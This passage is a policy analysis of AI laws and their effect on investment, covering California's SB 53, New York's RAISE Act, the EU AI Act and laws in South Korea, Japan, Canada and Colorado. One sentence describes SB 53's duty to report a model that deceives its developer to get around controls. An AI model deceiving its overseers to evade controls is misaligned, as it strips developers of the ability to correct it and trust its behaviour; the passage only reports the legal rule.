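The law's central requirement is a safety framework. Under the signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must use the framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights from theft, and uses outside evaluators. The law sets no standard for any of them, so a company could comply by honestly describing a weak approach. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

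This arrangement keeps costs down because each company enforces rules it chose. It also encourages vague promises, since a developer can break the law by skipping a specific test it promised, but takes much less legal risk if it promised only "appropriate" testing.

Under SB 53's incident rules, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report as soon as a theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Even if nobody gets hurt, SB 53 does require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

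The law's strongest part may be its protection for whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. But the new protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protection during drafting, so an outside tester who finds a danger has to rely on other laws.

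Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups still objected that a company might have to pay $1 million for a "paperwork error", but the law ties the fine to the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the fine, through a civil lawsuit.

### Which companies changed their position?

Anthropic's position changed the most. In August 2024 it told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. It supported SB 53 outright. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It argued that without a law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their own safety programmes.

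OpenAI and Meta did not campaign for SB 53, but they were much friendlier to it than to SB 1047. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmony with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI, but acknowledged that some provisions took account of start-ups. The University of California supported SB 53 as an institution, although many of its researchers had opposed SB 1047. The university stood to gain from the law, which also plans a public computing cluster that it would probably host if the state funds it.

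These changes suggest that the companies objected mainly to strict duties and liability rather than to laws that single out frontier developers. They also make a company's support for SB 53 a poor guide to how it would respond to a stricter bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed SB 53, argued that it should apply to risky models whatever the size of the developer, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's experts had similarly advised against thresholds based on a company's size. The argument is sound on safety but makes little sense as a response to worries about investment, because removing the revenue threshold would put the full duties on the small companies it protects.

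### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they did in early 2026.

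The amended Act closely follows SB 53. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Legislators dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The Act is still stricter than SB 53 in that it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

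The two states therefore avoided most of the duplication that opponents of state laws fear. A company can write one framework for both, but it will need staff who can decide within three days whether it must report an incident to New York.

While the stricter version awaited Hochul's decision, a Brooklyn laboratory called Reflection AI raised $2 billion. It planned to train frontier models and publish their weights, so the ban on risky releases would have applied to it if it grew large enough. As with Safe Superintelligence in California, its investors may have expected a milder law, but the bill did not lead them to insist that the company move to another state.

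### How much does compliance cost?

The most relevant official estimate of the compliance burden is for a federal rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations to report every quarter on their plans, security and safety tests. It estimated that this would take about 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together, which is $1 million a year at $200 an hour.

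Rinehart estimated that New York's bill would cost each company at most $562,000 in the first year. The estimate was for the version before the amendments, but the main work of writing a framework and reporting incidents has not changed. Even if a company paid that amount separately in each state, the total of $1.1 million would be about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties, and about 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue.

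The extra cost is probably lower for companies that already published similar documents. The California Legislature found that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 lets a company put the required information in the model report it would have published anyway. Neither state makes developers wait for official approval, a delay that could have made compliance very expensive.

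### How have developers complied?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and large developers published frameworks around that date. Anthropic, for example, released a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025 that explained how the company assessed risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

The first prominent accusation of a violation came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high, but it replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

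The dispute is a good example of how SB 53 works. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework would mainly have suffered embarrassment, but now it may be breaking the law. However, the argument depended on wording that OpenAI had written and could revise. Even if the Attorney General won such a case in court, the capped fine would hardly deter a company from launching a major product.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the reporting system works. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, combined information.

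### Did investment leave?

AI investment remained concentrated in California. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said that San Francisco Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024. Crunchbase, a company that tracks such deals, counted $122 billion for Bay Area AI companies in 2025, about 60% of the world total it recorded and 77% of the $159 billion for American AI companies. The remaining $37 billion went to the rest of California and all the other states, so New York's share of the American total must have been below 23%.

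The first quarter of 2026 was the first with SB 53 in force. Crunchbase counted $242 billion of AI investment worldwide that quarter, of which OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and the self-driving car company Waymo $16 billion. These three Bay Area companies received 69% of the total. SB 53 applies directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it evidently did not prevent them from raising sums that make its compliance costs trivial.

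These totals are much less informative about small start-ups. If Californian start-ups had lost $5 billion that quarter, the state's share of world AI investment would have fallen by only about two percentage points, and one large deal could have hidden the loss. There is little reason to expect such a loss from SB 53, which puts almost no duties on small companies. But NVCA's prediction was about SB 1047, and the success of OpenAI and Anthropic under a milder law cannot disprove it.

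The figures also record where a company has its headquarters, not where it spends the money. OpenAI's best-known data centre project is in Abilene, Texas, where construction began well before Newsom signed SB 53.

The best-known departures from California had causes other than AI laws. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas, and blamed a Californian law about schools and gender identity. A month later Musk, who also owned the AI developer xAI, publicly supported SB 1047. OpenAI, which had warned that talent would leave, promised California's Attorney General in October 2025 that it would stay in the state. It did so during negotiations over its corporate restructuring, so it had reasons unrelated to SB 53 to please the Attorney General. Lofgren's warning about incorporation is hard to test because OpenAI and Anthropic had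 incorporated in Delaware long before.

New laboratories are a better test than established ones. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in San Francisco, raised $2 billion in July 2025, the month SB 53 gained its duties for frontier developers. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round, still considered San Francisco a good place to build a frontier laboratory, though its investment does not prove that it was happy with the bill.

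The worldwide AI boom makes this evidence easier to misread. Investors everywhere were putting far more into AI, so investment in California could have grown quickly even if the law held it back. Measuring California's share of the total partly corrects for this, but a boom that favours a few giant companies also favours the place where they already are. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only 11 months, a short time for investors whose funds last a decade or more, and the duties in New York's law had not begun.

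State shares could also miss a real effect because the laws can apply to companies based elsewhere. New York's Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, and Wiener also intended California's rules to apply based on where a company's customers are. If the rules made a developer invest less, it might cut spending in Texas as well as in California, leaving California's share unchanged.

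## What has the EU's comprehensive AI Act meant for investment?

The European Union's AI Act goes much further than California's or New York's laws, and it is the most important real test of a comprehensive statute. Its most expensive duties have not taken effect, so the evidence so far is mostly about how investors respond to the prospect of rules.

### A frontier law inside a broad one

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the Act bans outright, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but require the most paperwork. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or assessing borrowers. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act's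 transparency duties apply more widely, and include the chatbot rule described earlier and a duty on makers of image and text generators to mark the output so that software can detect it.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), its basic duties concern documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer must also meet the further duties described earlier.

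This chapter is in effect a narrow frontier law inside a broad one. If the EU had passed it alone, it would look like a stricter SB 53, with a lower compute threshold, no revenue threshold and far higher fines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

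This chapter should place little burden on the loan-scoring start-up, whose problem is the high-risk rules. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

### Which part do companies object to?

The chapter on general-purpose models caused some of the fiercest arguments during the negotiations. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that the European Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the models. The final Act kept the chapter, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus,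 ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the general-purpose and high-risk rules. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose duties began on schedule on 2 August 2025.

Since then, complaints have centred on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that 77.5% of the AI developers in one consultation named the timetable for the high-risk rules as their main difficulty, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized businesses, 30% mentioned uncertainty about which rules applied, while 12% mentioned a lack of resources.

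Very few of these companies train frontier models, so the numbers are not evidence that OpenAI or Google minded their chapter less. But they suggest that ordinary businesses were struggling mainly to find out what the Act required, and that kind of uncertainty makes it worth delaying an investment. The loan-scoring start-up had a particularly good reason to wait. The first draft of the Act had listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, but more than four years later, in November 2025, the Commission was still planning an expert workshop to help determine whether AI tools for assessing creditworthiness counted as AI systems under the Act.

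### The €31 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the Act's cost came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF in Washington, in July 2021. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. A small business with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits if its turnover were €10 million.

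Mueller's calculation drew on a study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two partners to support the Commission's impact assessment. The study estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17% to all AI spending in Europe. CEPS said the figure should apply only to high-risk systems, which it assumed were 10% of all AI systems, and in full only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

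Mueller's €10.9 billion is 17% of about €64 billion of AI spending. If a tenth of that spending goes on high-risk systems, the correction cuts the cost to €1.1 billion, and further after allowing for the testing and documentation that companies do anyway. The predicted fall in investment also shrinks. A company with a fixed budget that pays 17% extra on every project can afford about 15% less AI, but if it pays the extra on only a tenth of its spending, it can afford about 1.7% less.

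About three weeks before CEPS published its objection, Mueller had said that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is mostly right. The Commission expected between 5% and 15% of systems to be high-risk, which on Mueller's spending figure would cost €0.5 billion to €1.6 billion a year. Mueller had counted whole industries, such as education and health, that together made up about 35% of the economy. At that share, the cost would be €3.8 billion a year. CEPS has the better reading of the law, since the Act covers particular uses within an industry. For example, a program that grades pupils is high-risk, but one that plans the school's bus routes is not.

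They also disagreed about quality-management systems, a company's internal procedures for making sure its products meet the rules. Mueller included the cost of setting one up. Commission staff left it out of their assessment because, they said, most companies making AI systems already had one. CEPS estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a medical-device manufacturer, which needs such a system under existing law. The 20-person start-up probably doesn't have one, and setting one up could cost roughly a tenth of its annual payroll. The Act can therefore be expensive for the young companies that venture capital funds even if its cost to Europe as a whole is low.

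None of these totals includes deterred investment in start-ups or the departure of entrepreneurs, the losses that matter most to the argument over investment. ITIF (2021) acknowledged that the Center for Data Innovation's analysis left out both, which ITIF considered impossible to quantify.

### Later figures

In a November 2025 staff document, the Commission repeated its original estimate that, if technical standards were available, providers of high-risk systems would together pay at most €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Without standards, it expected costs to rise by 34%, adding between €68 million and €204 million.

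The 34% is less reliable than it looks. It comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early, and two-fifths of those that answered the question could not give a figure. Using the middle of each range in the survey, and 80% for companies that expected a rise above 80%, gives an average of 34% only if the companies without a figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives 57%, or €113 million to €340 million a year. Late standards were probably costing businesses more than the Commission thought, which strengthened its case for a delay.

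Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) writes in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that the trade association DIGITALEUROPE estimates the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, more than five times the Commission's maximum estimate. The article also warns of a 20% fall in AI investment and a 40% loss of profits, repeating Mueller's figures more than four years after CEPS challenged them.

Bonefeld-Dahl's best evidence is a single abandoned project. Animals kept triggering a factory's safety barriers and stopping production at night, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell them from people. It dropped the project after assessing the Act's requirements for documentation, testing and monitoring. The article does not name the company, and safety rules exist to prevent failures such as a camera not recognising a person near a dangerous machine. Even so, the case is a clear example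 of the Act's high-risk rules deterring investment.

Another example is much weaker. Bonefeld-Dahl says a car company's employees create 300 small AI apps a week, and that the Act could treat each as a new generative AI model. But an app that only uses a model would fall far short of the one-third test in the Commission's guidelines.

### From "no pause" to a 16-month delay

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules, four months after refusing to pause the Act's timetable. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. European standards bodies were considering about 35 technical standards for the Act, and a company might need 6 to 12 months to implement one, according to the OECD's *Making digital regulation work*. Most of the standards would arrive too late for the August 2026 deadline.

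The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The delay could last up to 16 months. This would have been awkward for investors, who would have known the latest possible start but not the actual one. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main deadline it postponed.

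The table uses dates from the law firm Cooley and the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI output, for generators already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
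| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also reduced some duties. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality-management system, previously open only to those with fewer than ten employees. That should help the loan-scoring start-up with one of its largest costs. The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted the same for medical devices and radio equipment. The factory camera may still face similar duties, because the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

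Legislators rejected some of the relief the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to drop companies' duty to train their staff in AI, which it estimated would save €223 million a year, at least half of the €297 million to €433 million it expected from all the AI amendments. The final text still requires companies to support training, though it no longer requires a "sufficient" level of knowledge. The Commission's estimate was doubtful anyway, since it came from multiplying an assumed €1,000 per company by about 223,000 companies. The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates for the package overly simplistic and one-sided.

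Banks, which would be deployers of high-risk systems, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported in July that industry thought the wider programme of deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly bought time.

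Raposo's criticism matters for investment because investors who feared the high-risk duties in 2025 still have to plan for their cost in 2027. The delay helps if the standards arrive in time to show companies what to build. If the standards are late again, investors will reasonably expect another postponement, and some will put off their decisions. Consumer groups had warned the Commission that slowing down could discourage companies from investing in compliance. A firm that prepared for August 2026 spent money that rivals who hadn't prepared could keep for another 16 months.

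The new dates also give companies a reason to launch early. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The start-up could gain by releasing its loan tool before December 2027. The advantage may not last long, because banks will want a better version and a significant change would trigger the full duties.

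### What frontier developers still have to do

The rules for frontier developers stayed in force despite the delay, and the 2026 regulation strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. When one corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a product built on it, the AI Office now generally supervises both. The Commission estimated that its own version of this change would put at least 230 AI systems under the Office, plus up to 100 more on large online platforms. A developer that sells across Europe benefits from dealing with one regulator instead of 27, but that regulator will also know its products much better.

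Most leading Western developers have accepted the chapter's code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply. By 1 August 2025 its 26 full signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show that they do in some other way.

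Google signed the code even though it warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. The signatories still chose to keep selling in the EU under duties stricter than SB 53's, which fits the earlier reasoning that a developer will put up with a lot to keep a large market.

### Has investment fallen behind?

Europe attracts far less AI investment than the United States, and did so long before the Act. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) reports that between 2020 and 2025, 34% of the US's €1.33 trillion in venture capital went to AI, or about €452 billion, compared with 18% of Europe's €252 billion, or about €45 billion. At the US percentage, Europe would have invested €86 billion in AI, still less than a fifth of the American total. Most of the gap therefore comes from the small size of European venture capital overall, which an AI law cannot explain.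 The Act could have affected the share of European venture capital that went to AI, but that share has been rising and has reached 27%.

Annual figures show no obvious break in investment when the Act came into force in August 2024. According to Stanford's AI Index, private AI investment in Germany, Sweden and France together rose 63%, from about $5.5 billion in 2023 to $8.9 billion in 2024. It grew by almost the same percentage in the US and by 19% in Britain. Sweden accounted for about 70% of the three countries' increase, so a few large deals could have produced it. The comparison doesn't support the idea that investors moved from the EU to Britain, but it is too weak to show that the Act did no harm.

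The US then pulled much further ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American private AI investment at $285.9 billion in 2025, up 162% in a year. Worldwide investment rose 127.5%, so the combined share of all other countries fell. Those countries include Britain and others with no comprehensive AI statute, which makes the Act unlikely to be the main cause of the fall.

Broader totals can mislead. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* estimates that the EU invested about €257 billion in AI in 2023, 41% of it in skills. *AI Watch*, an earlier series of Commission estimates, put the 2019 total at between €7.9 billion and €9 billion. A thirtyfold rise in four years is not credible, so most of the difference must come from the change of method.

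Europe has several other disadvantages. Its investors provide most of the money in early rounds for EU AI start-ups, but only 26% in deals above €25 million. Most late-stage capital comes from the US and Britain, so American and British funds have not avoided companies covered by the Act, although a start-up that depends on them may find it easier to grow abroad. Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues (2025) add in *Europe's AI Imperative* that Europe's public supercomputers are considerable but not enough to train the most advanced models. Electricity is expensive too. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found in a 2024 report on competitiveness that EU companies paid two to three times as much for it as American ones.

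Draghi also blamed regulation, so supporters of the Act cannot fairly cite only his report's figures on energy. In a passage that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) quotes, he warned that an "[e]xcessive regulatory and administrative burden" could make EU companies less competitive. He was criticising the combined burden of EU rules, of which the AI Act is one part.

ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and Mistral had both signed the letter asking the Commission to suspend the general-purpose rules. In September 2025, a month after those rules began, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. Both companies had good reason to want lighter rules, but these ones did not stop the investment.

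### Late and missing products

Companies have often launched AI products late in the EU or withheld them. The table lists some of the best-known cases and the legal obstacle, where known.

| Product | What happened | Legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Unavailable for four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international launch | Data protection |
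| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | Reached Britain in July 2023 and the EU in May 2024 | None stated |
| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused the European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached American iPhones in October 2024 and EU ones in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Reached the EU and Britain in February 2025, more than two months after the US | None stated |

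The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply to any of these products at the time. Companies may have delayed launches in anticipation of those duties, but in the cases where the obstacle is known, it was a different law. Sora's delay was just as long in Britain, which had no AI statute. Claude is a better example for critics of EU regulation, since it reached Britain ten months before the EU, but Anthropic launched it in the EU before the Act came into force.

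In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. According to reports at the time, the problem was data protection. The same month Meta released its open model Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although training it had taken about four times as much computation as the threshold for the AI Act's frontier rules. The multimodal models Meta withheld that autumn were much smaller. If the frontier rules had been the obstacle, Meta would have had more reason to withhold the larger model.

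The Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU, but that figure combines all these causes. Legislators need to know which law is responsible, even if a business waiting for a product hardly cares. Repealing the AI Act would not have brought ChatGPT back to Italy any sooner, because data-protection authorities could still order a company to stop processing Europeans' data. Apple feared that competition law would force it to open its software to rivals.

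The high-risk rules could cause losses that never appear in a list like this. Newspapers report it when OpenAI holds back a video generator, but outsiders usually don't find out when a manufacturer gives up on a factory camera or a fund decides not to back a loan-scoring tool.

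## How have other broad AI laws fared in South Korea, Japan, Canada and Colorado?

South Korea's broad AI law is in force with small fines, and Japan's has no fines. Canada's bill lapsed before Parliament finished considering it, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. All four covered many industries, but the duties they placed on companies differed widely, so comparing them helps show whether businesses object to a law's breadth, the burden of its duties or uncertainty about what it means.

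### South Korea

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, calls the legislative process rushed and partly inspired by the EU's Act. Part of the Act is industrial policy, and the bodies it creates include a national committee chaired by the president, a centre to plan the industry's development and a safety research institute (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

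The rest of the Act imposes duties on companies, which Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides into transparency duties for generative and "high-impact" AI and safety duties for frontier models. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, label realistic AI-generated content, and provide human oversight of high-impact systems in fields such as health care and nuclear safety. According to the website Sea and Job, these fields include credit scoring, so the loan-scoring start-up would have duties in Seoul as it would in Paris. The frontier duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as California's, but with no revenue threshold. Like the EU, South Korea has therefore included a small set of frontier rules in a broad law.

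The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,400 according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. At the earlier assumption of $150,000 a year per employee, that is less than the start-up spends on one employee in two months. The science ministry can also order a company to suspend or correct its activities, which could cost far more in lost sales. But the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, and according to the US International Trade Administration, it will generally postpone both investigations and fines until that period ends.

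Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that start-ups still complained about vague wording and feared that compliance would hold them back. Jie (2026), in *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*, found that many companies were still unsure what the law required ten days before it took effect. They had good reason to be unsure because, as Yoo notes, the government had not released important decrees and guidelines in advance. President Lee Jae Myung asked officials to listen to the industry, and the ministry planned a support centre for companies.

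A $20,400 fine that nobody will have to pay before 2027 explains little of this unease. A start-up has to design its product now, and a bank that buys a loan-scoring tool will want one that complies with the law, however small the fine. The grace period will help if clear guidance arrives before it ends. The ministry has said it might extend the period, according to Firstpost's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. An extension would spare companies some fines but leave them unsure when enforcement will begin. EU legislators avoided this problem by choosing fixed dates for the high-risk rules.

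### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, covers research, development and use of AI across the economy. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* describes it as a "fundamental law", a Japanese type of statute that sets basic policies and leaves the details for later. Companies are supposed to cooperate with the government's policies, but face no fine if they don't. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that the government relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. It could publicly name a company that misuses AI, which might worry a large Japanese bank more than a fine under South Korea's law would. Older laws, including the Penal Code, still apply.

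The government chose this design to attract investment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a minister wanted to make Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". The firm puts private AI investment there in 2023 at $680 million, about a sixth of Britain's. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the government leaned towards strong regulation in early 2024, but changed its mind as other large countries came to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation and as it worried about falling behind.

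Japan had no AI statute in 2023, so an AI statute cannot have caused the low investment that worried the government. CoinGeek's *Japan bids for most AI friendly country title under new bill* cites a total of less than $6 billion over a decade, behind the smaller economies of Sweden, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. A promise of light regulation may keep the problem from getting worse, but it does not remove whatever had been keeping investors away.

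The Act also does little for the people supporters of a comprehensive law want to help. For example, a Japanese borrower wrongly rejected by an AI tool gets no new right to an explanation or an appeal. The Act covers a broad range of subjects, but it would not satisfy Britain's human rights committee.

### Canada

Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law for businesses. AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results. It left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, along with most of what companies would have to do. In 2023 the government expected those regulations to take about two years after the bill passed.

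The penalties were much clearer than the duties. A company that broke the main requirements could have been liable for up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. For the most serious offences, the limits were C$25 million and 5%. The 3% limit matches the EU's for developers of general-purpose models. An investor in 2022 therefore knew the maximum penalty but not what a company would have to do to avoid it, which is close to the first row of the earlier investment table, where the firm waits to see the rules.

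The government tried to fix the problem in late 2023 with amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose models. The amendments did not satisfy critics. Attard-Frost (2025), a researcher on AI governance, lists complaints about the vague scope, a consultation that excluded many people, and the lack of an independent regulator. The last two complaints came largely from people who wanted a stronger law, so it would be wrong to say that business defeated AIDA. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) argues that the government's missed opportunities delayed the bill so long that it died, and notes how much of the bill the government had tied to economic development.

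AIDA and the privacy reform in the same bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. Members of Parliament never held a final vote on the bill.

Canada has not tried another comprehensive AI law. Ha (2026) reports in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that the national strategy of June 2026 concentrates on jobs, sovereignty and wider use of AI. Eleven days later, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, introduced a separate privacy bill, C-36. According to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), the bill would create rights against automated decisions and allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue. The law professor Michael Geist estimates that it will not take effect until about 2030.

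The new bill updates privacy law instead of creating one statute for all AI, but it could still help a rejected borrower. Its maximum fines are at least as high as AIDA's. The law is not due until 2030, which gives companies years to prepare, but an investor may doubt that it will stay unchanged until then.

### Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, which helped make decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and medical care. It required developers of these systems and the organisations using them (deployers) to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) describes the main duties. Developers had to document how they trained a system and report significant discrimination risks to the state's attorney general. Deployers needed a risk-management policy, yearly reviews,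 notices to the people affected and a way for them to appeal.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these requirements. The exemption would not have helped the 20-person start-up, because it develops the loan tool and the bank deploys it.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but wrote that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have" on a growing industry. He worried that differing state rules would discourage innovation, and asked legislators to improve the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had planned it with a legislator in Connecticut, but that state's governor threatened a veto and Colorado went ahead alone. The Colorado attorney general's office, unlike Polis, worried that the bill might be too weak.

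An official task force then spent months looking for changes everyone could accept. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) records firm disagreement about the duty of care, the exemption for small deployers and how much an AI system had to contribute to a decision for the law to apply. The legislature failed to pass a revision that spring. A compromise reached in a special session in August 2025 collapsed within days, and legislators only delayed the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

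Rodriguez blamed the technology industry, saying it would rather go back to the 2024 law than accept the compromise (Kiowa County Press). The software trade group BSA said the deal "fell short". If Rodriguez was right, companies probably expected never to have to obey the 2024 law, since they had called it unworkable and the compromise was milder.

They never did. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered xAI's request. The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May.

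Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new Act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Instead, the start-up must tell the bank what the loan tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its known limitations are. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then ask the bank to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained person review the decision. The Act also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to someone else.

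Colorado's maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, close to South Korea's limit. But Colorado's consumer-protection law counts each affected consumer as a separate violation, so a bank that failed to notify 1,000 rejected applicants could in theory owe $20 million. Until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first.

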